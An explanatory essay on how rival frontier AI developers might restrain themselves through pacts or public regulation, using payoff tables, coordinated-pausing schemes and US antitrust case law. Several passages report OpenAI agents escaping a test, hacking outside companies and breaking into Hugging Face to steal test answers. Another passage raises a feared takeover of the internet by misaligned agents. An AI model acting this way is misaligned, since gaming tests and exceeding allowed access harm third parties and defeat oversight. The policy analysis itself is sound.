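# Private Restraint Agreements and Public Regulation: How Competing AI Companies Can Hold Back Together

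## The problem and the two routes out of it

In a private restraint agreement, competing companies each hold back on condition that the others do too. Public regulation aims at the same result through binding rules, which a legislature or an authorised agency makes and the state enforces. In artificial intelligence, the choice between them concerns a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability. These are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Several of their leaders now say that the field is moving too fast. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI,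 Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

Companies that want to hold back together can make a pact, or they can ask governments to bind everyone. "Pact" here means any agreement among companies to restrain themselves that no statute requires, whether it is a contract, a shared pledge or the rules of an industry body.

### Why one company does not simply slow down

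Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, acknowledge that any of the AI companies could in theory slow down tomorrow, but they list three obstacles: competition to build stronger models, a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China, and the prospective stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave a less commercial reason in a June 2026 essay, which Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A pause by one company, Anthropic wrote, "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. If the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, the pause may make matters worse.

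The table shows the trap for two companies, A and B, that each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented scores for how good each outcome is in that company's own view, counting both money and safety.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, racing brings A 5 instead of 3. If A expects B to race, racing brings it 1 instead of 0. So A races in both cases, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI race after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition conceding that no single laboratory could ease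 off under "intense competitive pressure".

The fullest early treatment is by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who were then all at OpenAI. They class a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem: everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. Their condition for cooperation is simple. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B's holding back. Then A should hold back only if

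*p* × (both hold back) + (1 − *p*) × (A alone holds back) > *p* × (A alone races) + (1 − *p*) × (both race).

With the numbers above, this becomes 3*p* > 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which no probability satisfies. Trust alone achieves nothing here, because even a company certain of its rival's good faith gains 2 by cheating.

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome when everybody defects. These factors interact. For example, if any company that races while its rival holds back faces a penalty of 3, its payoff falls from 5 to 2. A then does better by holding back when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* exceeds one half. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B, so anything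 that lets A see what B is doing becomes useful. If the same penalty instead falls on every company that races, whatever its rival does, racing brings A 2 or −2 and holding back brings 3 or 0, so A does better by holding back even if it doesn't trust B at all. This is much of the attraction of a statute, although a contract with a large enough penalty would change the payoffs in the same way for the companies that signed it.

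Repetition also helps, because companies that meet again can retaliate. If each would respond to a single breach by racing in every later round, then with these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile as long as the chance of another comparable round is at least one half. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress makes the situation more like a game played once. Companies that expect few remaining rounds have less to fear from retaliation. The warning now seems more relevant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says a main reason to slow down is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI.

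### Where the table misleads

The table depends on a real advantage to going first, which may not exist. Late entrants can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a company that raced alone would get less than 3, mutual restraint sustains itself once the companies trust each other enough.

A company may also prefer restraint even if it acts alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies. According to Altman's account in Axios, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A developer whose greatest fear is its own next model does not face the 0 in the table. It has a reason to stop whether or not other companies agree to, so waiting for them would be an excuse.

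Beliefs about rivals matter as much. A company that thinks its rivals are harmless may lose business by falling behind, but it cannot justify continuing on the grounds that a reckless competitor would take the lead. The opposite belief is probably more common. Felstead suggests that each laboratory may think it is more careful than the rest and conclude that it should keep going, although they cannot all be the most careful.

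The equal payoffs are a simplification. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking for a slower race was winning it at the time. A freeze is worth more to the leader than to the company in third place, so the two payoffs of 3 might be a 4 and a 2, and the trailing company may want something in return. Restraint also comes in degrees. A company can skimp on safety without meaning to, and its rivals can misread its behavior.

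Finally, the table leaves out customers. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but good for everyone else, and Askell and colleagues point out that antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrict competition, exists to preserve such competition. They compare the race on safety to pollution, which harms the public as well as the producers. Much of the legal argument over pacing is about whether the race is more like a price war or more like pollution.

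### What a duty to seek mutual restraint asks

A company that thinks the race is dangerous but that stopping alone would be useless can still try to change the payoffs. The clearest reason to say it must try is a commitment the company has made itself. Anthropic, for example, wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A conditional promise like this means little if the company does nothing to help bring the condition about.

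This is a duty to try, because success depends on rivals, judges and legislators, who are free to refuse. But signing a letter takes little effort. The 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause for six months drew tens of thousands of signatures but, according to Felstead, "changed nothing", because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. A serious effort requires a company to give something up, by disclosing information, delaying a product, or using up political influence to support a rule that would bind the company itself.

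The effort must also go towards an arrangement with a decent chance of working. Anthropic itself has said that a credible pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to verify one another, with an agreed trigger, an agreed end and someone to adjudicate. A company proposes very little if it calls for restraint without specifying any of these conditions, or if it puts all its effort into a bill it expects to fail while a workable pact is within reach.

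The terms must also be fair. If the leading company proposes that everyone freeze at their current position, it is proposing to keep its lead. A rough test of fairness is whether the company would accept the same terms if it were in second place.

The duty does not require a company to accept the payoff of 0. On the table's assumptions, it may keep developing while it seeks an agreement. But it does have reason to take steps alone when they require little sacrifice and make agreement easier. For example, Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. These evaluators give rivals better evidence than a press release would. A rival that refuses at first can still change its mind. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said after the July breach that the pace of development might have to be limited.

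Sceptics can fairly object that effort is easy to fake. On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for government. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that otherwise the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that come to serve the companies they regulate. Sacks overlooks the 0 in the table, but he has a point about the evidence, because outsiders learn more from sacrifices a company has already made than from those it promises to make once everyone else does.

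### From separate choices to a statute

Restraint can take a range of forms between a company acting alone and a legislature passing a law. The most useful ways to distinguish them are by who makes the rule, who checks compliance and who punishes violations.

| Form | Who makes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel independent choices | Each company, for itself | The company, and any outsider it lets in | Nobody, apart from customers, staff and the press |
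| Shared pledge | The companies jointly, often with a government as host | Each company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody with legal power |
| Contract | The parties | The parties, or an inspector they name | A court, if a party sues |
| Common auditor | Each company and the auditor, in separate contracts | The auditor | The auditor, by triggering a pause; a court, if the company ignores it |
| Industry body | The members, through the body | The body's inspectors | The body, by fines or expulsion |
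| Statute | A legislature or its agency | The agency, or evaluators it approves | The state, by fines or by blocking a release |

Real arrangements mix these. The accord that company leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 is a pledge with hired auditors attached, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit with a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. The public knows very few details of that arrangement, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Older industries mix them too. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear operators' institute with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear body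 as more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

The stronger private options in the table are also legally riskier for companies. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but Felstead shows that they also help a plaintiff prove an agreement among competitors. Separate choices carry little legal risk and have little force, while a contract has more of both. Only a statute largely removes this conflict, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy, but it is difficult to get one passed.

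### Four tests

Four tests apply to any form of restraint, and each helps determine whether a company pursuing it is fulfilling the duty.

The first question is whether the companies may lawfully make this arrangement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an antitrust suit, brought soon after the September endorsements, that accused four developers of coordinating to slow AI development. If the law forbids the arrangement, the duty becomes to seek permission or legislation.

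Enforceability concerns the 5 in the payoff table. It depends on whether others can detect a company that races in secret, and whether that company then loses more than it gained by racing.

Legitimacy is about who had the right to decide. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A pact could pass every other test and still fail this one.

Reach means whether the rule binds the developers who matter, including companies that refuse to join, publishers of models anyone can download, and laboratories in other countries. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of companies under authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

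### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asks all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. None does.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes an open letter acknowledging that AI poses a risk of human extinction.
- July 2023: Leading developers give the White House voluntary safety commitments.
- May 2024: Developers make further commitments at a summit in Seoul.
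- March 2025: The Frontier Model Forum announces its information-sharing agreement.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic discloses that its unreleased Claude Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden software flaws.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first frontier developer to do so by Axios' account.
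- 14 July 2026: Hassabis wants a US-led standards body with power to slow the industry, Constantin reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026).
- 20 July 2026: The Trump administration is weighing an independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test and hacked at least two companies.
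- 28 July 2026: Laboratory staff publish "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington for help in building the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his essay, and leaders at three rival companies endorse it.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms work on a joint standards body, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
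- By 21 September 2026: Plaintiffs file the antitrust suit over the slowdown.
- 22 September 2026: Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing, Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).
- 28 September 2026: The planned body has a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).
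- 29 September 2026: Trump and six company leaders sign the White House accord.
- November 2026: Amodei outlines five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
- By 20 November 2026: California unveils AI safety proposals that include emergency shutdowns, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).
- By 4 December 2026: Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it, by the count of Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
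- 4 December 2026: Developers have agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.
- 31 December 2026: The White House's deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors falls.

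## Choosing what to restrain

What a company wants to restrain largely determines whether it needs a pact, a statute or only its own resolve. A company can publish an accident report on its own, but it cannot slow a whole industry's research by itself. The table lists five candidates for restraint, from the least burdensome for the companies to the most.

| Restraint | What a company can do alone | What needs agreement | What needs law |
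|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Publish its own incidents | A confidential exchange in a common format | Reports from companies that would rather keep quiet |
| Common tests | Let outsiders test its models | The same tests for all, including on unreleased models | Tests of companies that refuse them |
| Release conditions | Hold back its own model | One threshold for every signatory | Power to block a release |
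| A pause after a failed test | Stop work on the model that failed | A halt to rivals' work on similar models | A halt by companies that signed nothing |
| A limit on the speed of progress | Slow its own research | A common limit and a way to measure it | A limit on everyone, with little antitrust risk |

Incident reports and common tests cause a company some embarrassment and reveal a few of its secrets. Release conditions reduce its sales, and a pause or a speed limit can make it fall behind its competitors.

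### Restraints that leave development alone

The July 2026 breach is a good argument for sharing incident reports. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. According to Nolan, OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own testing until days later. A shared channel for such reports might have shortened the delay.

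Amodei has since said that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A developer that publishes its own incidents alone looks more dangerous than rivals that keep quiet, so the incentives in the payoff table apply here too, though more weakly. A confidential exchange of incident reports that also covers near misses removes most of that disadvantage, and it carries little legal risk if the reports leave out prices and product plans.

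In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. Felstead sees a weakness in testing only models that were already public. A bad result would have arrived after customers had the model. Testing a rival's unreleased model is more useful but more delicate, because the tester learns what the rival is about to sell. It probably requires a contract or an outside tester that both companies trust. Common tests don't restrain anyone by themselves, but the stricter restraints depend on them, because a rule about dangerous models needs a measurement that all the companies accept.

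Under a release condition, a model may not launch until it passes the test. A company can apply one to itself, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and governments can impose them too. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The administration published few rules for these decisions, so developers could hardly know in advance what would get a model approved. A statute could at least state the grounds for restricting a release. Amodei had already called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

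Release conditions don't cover models kept inside the company, though, which is a large gap. One of the two models in the July breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Developers also use AI models to build the next ones. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's June essay *When AI builds itself*. A company could therefore hold back every product and still race to build better models. The lost revenue would slow it somewhat, but perhaps not much if its investors are patient.

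### A pause after a failed test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing, which applies to development itself. Felstead sets out its five steps. Suppose company A has trained a new model, and the test is whether it can break into a well-defended network without human help.

1. A, or a tester it hires, evaluates the model for dangerous capabilities. The model breaks in.
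2. A stops all further training and fine-tuning of that model. It also stops developing and deploying similar models, and it publishes no related research.
3. Two other developers, B and C, learn that a model with a dangerous capability exists. They too stop developing and deploying similar models, and they hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
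5. The companies resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

B and C stop too, even though their own models have not failed any test. One justification is that a similar model may well have the same capability. Another is that, without this step, honesty would put A at a serious disadvantage. In the payoff table, A gets 0 if it stops while B carries on, so a company that expects this has a strong reason to test less rigorously. If the failure stops B as well, A gets 3 and can test thoroughly without losing ground to B.

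But a rule that lets one company's failure halt the others is open to abuse. If C is far behind and its weaker models don't count as "similar", C can catch up while A and B pause. It might then welcome finding a dangerous capability in a model it can do without. So it matters who runs the tests and how "similar" is defined. A definition based on the computing power used in training would be fairly easy to check but would miss a smaller model with the same capability. A definition based on capability would cover that model, but only after someone had tested everything B and C were working on. The ban on publishing may also keep independent safety researchers from helping during the pause.

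Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. They differ in why B stops when A's model fails.

In the voluntary version, A pauses, the news spreads, and B faces public pressure to do the same. The legal risk is small because the companies have not agreed to anything. But B has no obligation to stop, and it may decide that it can tolerate the pressure.

In the contract version, A, B and C promise one another to hire a third party to run the tests, to report any failure to the others, and to pause. B now stops because continuing would breach the contract. This is far more reliable, but it is an agreement among competitors to develop and supply less, and Felstead considers the antitrust risk considerable.

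In the version with a common auditor, the companies make no direct promises to each other. Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests every frontier model the companies develop. When A's model fails, the auditor tells A to pause and tells B and C that another developer's model has failed, which obliges them to pause too. The auditor could do this without showing A's secrets to B. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend in court, though A's failure still reduces B's output.

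If a statute or regulation requires B to stop, B can obey without violating antitrust law. The requirement also applies to a fourth company, D, which would never have signed a contract.

OpenAI already has something like the voluntary version. In its safety policy, it pledges to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level, until it can build better controls. After the July breach, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that line, but Nolan reported at the end of the month that the company had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI did deactivate and encrypt the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it. That is roughly the second step of the scheme, applied to one model, without the notification that would stop B and C. The episode also shows a problem with voluntary triggers, since the company that would have to stop is the one that decides whether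 it has reached the threshold.

A rival's progress can also trigger restraint. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Felstead objects that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close, so it sets no clear standard that OpenAI could later change.

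### A limit on speed

Unlike a pause, which starts only after something goes wrong, a speed limit applies even when every model passes its tests. This makes it the most expensive restraint for the companies and the hardest to define.

One possible yardstick is the length of software task that a model can reliably complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's essay puts the doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven on the earlier trend. Suppose, for illustration, that developers agreed to return to seven. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. A year later, models would manage tasks of about 39 hours at the agreed pace, instead of 96 hours at the current one.

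This gives a rough idea of how long a limit would have to last. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On the slower trend each doubling takes three months longer, so gaining one year takes four doublings and gaining two years takes eight. The companies would have to respect the limit for 28 to 56 months, which is a long time for competitors to keep a promise. To gain the same time sooner, they would need a much stricter limit.

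Models may also exceed the range this metric can measure. METR, the evaluation institute that produces it, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its existing tasks could measure. Developers could instead limit inputs, such as the computing power used for training, but better algorithms would then let progress continue within the limit.

Amodei's own version of pacing avoids part of this problem. He asks companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. This describes a checkpoint at which each model waits until the safety work on it is finished, however long that takes. A checkpoint requires no measure of overall progress, but somebody must have the authority to tell a company that its work isn't finished.

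Any company can slow its own research, but a common limit is legally different because it is a plain output restriction, meaning an agreement among competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. The Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit claim a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Of the five restraints, this one has the strongest case for a statute.

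### What the companies proposed in 2026

Anthropic started with one of the more demanding restraints. In the June essay for the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company's conditional promise to join a verified pause comes from this essay. Its second condition is that systems for verifying a pause must exist. None existed at the time, so the promise did not yet require Anthropic to slow down. The company did undertake to research those systems and to organise conversations with policymakers, civil society and other developers.

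Favaro and Clark acknowledge that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the equipment has many other uses, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think the world has that long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", which seems fair. The following week, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

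The July employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was more modest. Its signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want one, but want to be able to slow down later with a third party's support.

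They also chose a narrower target than AI progress in general. The tools would pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building AI. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees eventually signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The think tank adds that the letter leaves the pacing mechanisms undefined. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies, among them Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, agreed on the problem. But signing it committed no company to any restraint, so it is weak evidence of willingness to sacrifice anything.

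Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and set out a three-step plan. The first step is the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The other two steps are only proposals. In one, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the other, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

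Embedded evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but they do not slow progress themselves. A promise to limit the rate of progress belongs to the second step, where Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. He asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could hold the "safety talks" that a coordinated slowdown requires, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Karpf suspects that Anthropic would revise any of these proposals that got in its way. It is still reasonable to begin with evaluators, because rivals cannot rely on a limit that nobody can check. Amodei's November sequel again distinguishes between what he wants legislation to do and what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

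### Are the companies already free to slow down?

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the September endorsements a rare moment of agreement among competing laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Altman had told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" as models grow more capable.

Two days after Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the risks of AI at an event where he also took a call from President Trump on stage, 凤凰网 reports. On the call, Trump described the push for a slowdown as politically motivated. Huang has an obvious interest, since AI developers buy his chips, but his view would matter a great deal if it were right. The payoff table gives each company only 1 when both race, on the assumption that racing is dangerous. If the danger is small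 and the true figure is 4, both companies do better by racing than by holding back, and a pact would merely deprive customers of better products.

Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had a different objection. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence would be for them to "agree" not to build it. He would not accept suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In an interview relayed by 凤凰网, he added that companies have a basic duty to make their own products safe and should not seek exemptions in return.

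Sacks is right about the less demanding restraints. No company needs an exemption to publish its incidents, admit outside testers, delay its own release or shelve a model that fails the company's own test. Some joint work can probably start now too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Sacks also supports some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors are truly independent.

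Sacks's advice works less well for a speed limit. If he means that each company should slow down separately, each risks the payoff of 0. If he means that they should "agree", as he wrote, he is recommending a pact while rejecting the legal protection it may need. He calls the industry a duopoly, but that leaves out three other frontier developers, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. A pact between two companies could work only if those three were too far behind to take the lead.

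Sacks has a better argument in product liability, which he thinks already disciplines the companies. He sided with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe technology. Liability could in principle change the payoffs in the table without any pact. Suppose that racing raises the chance of a serious accident by *q*, and that such an accident would cost the company *D* in damages. Racing then yields 5 − *qD* if the rival holds back and 1 − *qD* if it races, while holding back still yields 3 and 0 respectively. Sacks's argument therefore holds if *qD* exceeds 2, because each company then does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

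The damages, *D*, needed to deter racing may be more than a company can pay. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident, damages must exceed 20, which is four times the best payoff in the table. If it adds only one point, they must exceed 200. Liability therefore deters frequent, moderate harms better than rare disasters. Amodei fears such a disaster, in which a swarm of misaligned agents uses a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He worries that this could happen within 6 to 12 months.

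Product liability also fits poorly when an AI system is not yet a product. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was at fault. That may make companies more careful about what they sell, but it is less clear what the rule would do about a research prototype that escapes from a test before it is offered for sale.

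## Testing whether a pact is an illegal cartel

The main US law against cartels is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Nearly every business contract restrains somebody, so the courts read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. A judge examining a pact between AI companies would first ask whether they had agreed to anything, and then whether they had agreed to restrict output. Courts usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification. With most other agreements, the judge weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

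A company can't rely on the goodwill of one administration, because other parties can sue too. Felstead lists the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties, who bring most antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison.

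### Agreement or parallel conduct

Competitors often do the same thing at the same time without agreeing to. MLex (2026) gives the standard example of two gas stations across the street from each other. They can legally watch each other and raise their prices to the same level, as long as they don't collude. Similarly, two AI companies might each shelve a model after reading the same alarming test results.

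Plaintiffs must allege more than such a coincidence for their case to proceed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the subscribers had described parallel behaviour and merely asserted that a conspiracy lay behind it. They also quoted the head of one phone company, who had said publicly that moving into a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The Court didn't think this remark suggested an agreement.

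An older case is less favorable to the AI companies. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received it. Each also stood to lose business if it complied alone. The distributors largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had talked to each other, but the Court held that knowingly joining a common plan was enough to make them a conspiracy.

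By this reasoning, a court could use the payoff table to infer an agreement. In the table, a company that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so holding back would be odd unless it expected the rival to do the same. A developer that would have stopped anyway, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped in July, can answer with records of its own reasons, ideally written before it knew what its rivals would do.

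A company can face legal action for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival never agrees. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition", and it has used that power against such invitations. In 2006 it settled a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to signal terms for ending a price war with its main rival.

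### Output restrictions

If a restraint is per se illegal, the court condemns it without considering its reasons or effects. Even if an AI company had overwhelming evidence of danger, the judge would not consider it. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that output limits ordinarily get this treatment because they are so likely to harm competition. A plain promise among rivals to stop developing models closely resembles an output limit.

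But the Court did not apply the per se rule when the NCAA, the association that runs American college sports, limited how many college football games could appear on television. The Court reasoned that a sports league can't exist unless competitors agree on some rules, so it examined the restriction under the rule of reason, but still struck it down. Felstead adds that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Sometimes they take a "quick look" instead, a shortened inquiry for cases in which anyone with a basic knowledge of economics could see the harm.

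AI companies would struggle with the sports argument because they can sell chatbots without a pact, whereas a football team can't play a match without an opponent. Judges' inexperience is probably the better argument, since they have seen many agreements to make less cement but few that depend on whether a model can break into a network. The companies could also argue that slower improvement isn't a cut in output, since they would sell as many subscriptions as before using their existing models. This seems weaker, because worse products harm customers much as scarcer ones do.

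### Safety as a justification

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs must first show that the pact substantially harms competition. The companies then offer a justification that concerns competition, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

Safety is hard to fit into this procedure. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's reply that this argument was a "frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. The Court also rejected the argument that some products are too dangerous for ordinary competition. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts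 can all kill people, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute.

The Supreme Court kept to this position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it unanimously refused to give college sports special treatment on the basis of their social value. A federal appeals court had been more open to social arguments in *United States v. Brown University* (1993), where a group of elite universities had agreed not to use financial aid to compete for students. The court sent the case back so that the trial judge could properly consider whether the agreement had helped poorer students to attend. But even there, the argument was partly that the agreement gave more customers access to the product.

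AI companies would therefore do better to present safety as product quality. Business customers may hesitate to buy an AI agent if they cannot tell whether it is safe, and a common test could bring them into the market. This is a respectable justification for a common test or a release condition. It works poorly for a speed limit that applies even to models that pass, because the companies would then be repeating the engineers' argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

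### Four versions of a pause in court

The table applies these tests to the four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | Is there an agreement? | Does it restrict output? | Likely result in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No, if each company really decides alone | Each company restricts only its own | Lawful |
| Contract | Yes, in writing | Yes, because A's failed test stops B | Serious risk of per se illegality |
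| Common auditor | Yes with the auditor, and perhaps by inference among the companies | Yes, for the same reason | Some chance of the rule of reason |
| Statute | No | Yes, but the law requires it | Lawful |

Companies that sign separate contracts with a common auditor could still be found to have formed a cartel. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp describes "hub and spoke" cartels, in which a manager makes a separate deal with each member. He notes that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but doesn't specify who must agree. Many courts also want evidence of an understanding among the members themselves. That would be easy to find with a common auditor because, as in *Interstate Circuit*, the plan makes sense only if the others join, so each developer would sign on the assumption that the others were signing too.

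The auditor does add a reason to treat the pause differently from a cartel. Felstead thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests, with no discretion, could support an argument for the rule of reason. This auditor stops work only when a model fails, not to raise profits as a cartel manager would. The argument is weaker if the companies can dismiss the auditor or adjust the thresholds when business is bad.

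A company's separate choice can quickly become an agreement. For example, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the rival presumably has to consent to the help, and Felstead concludes that the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

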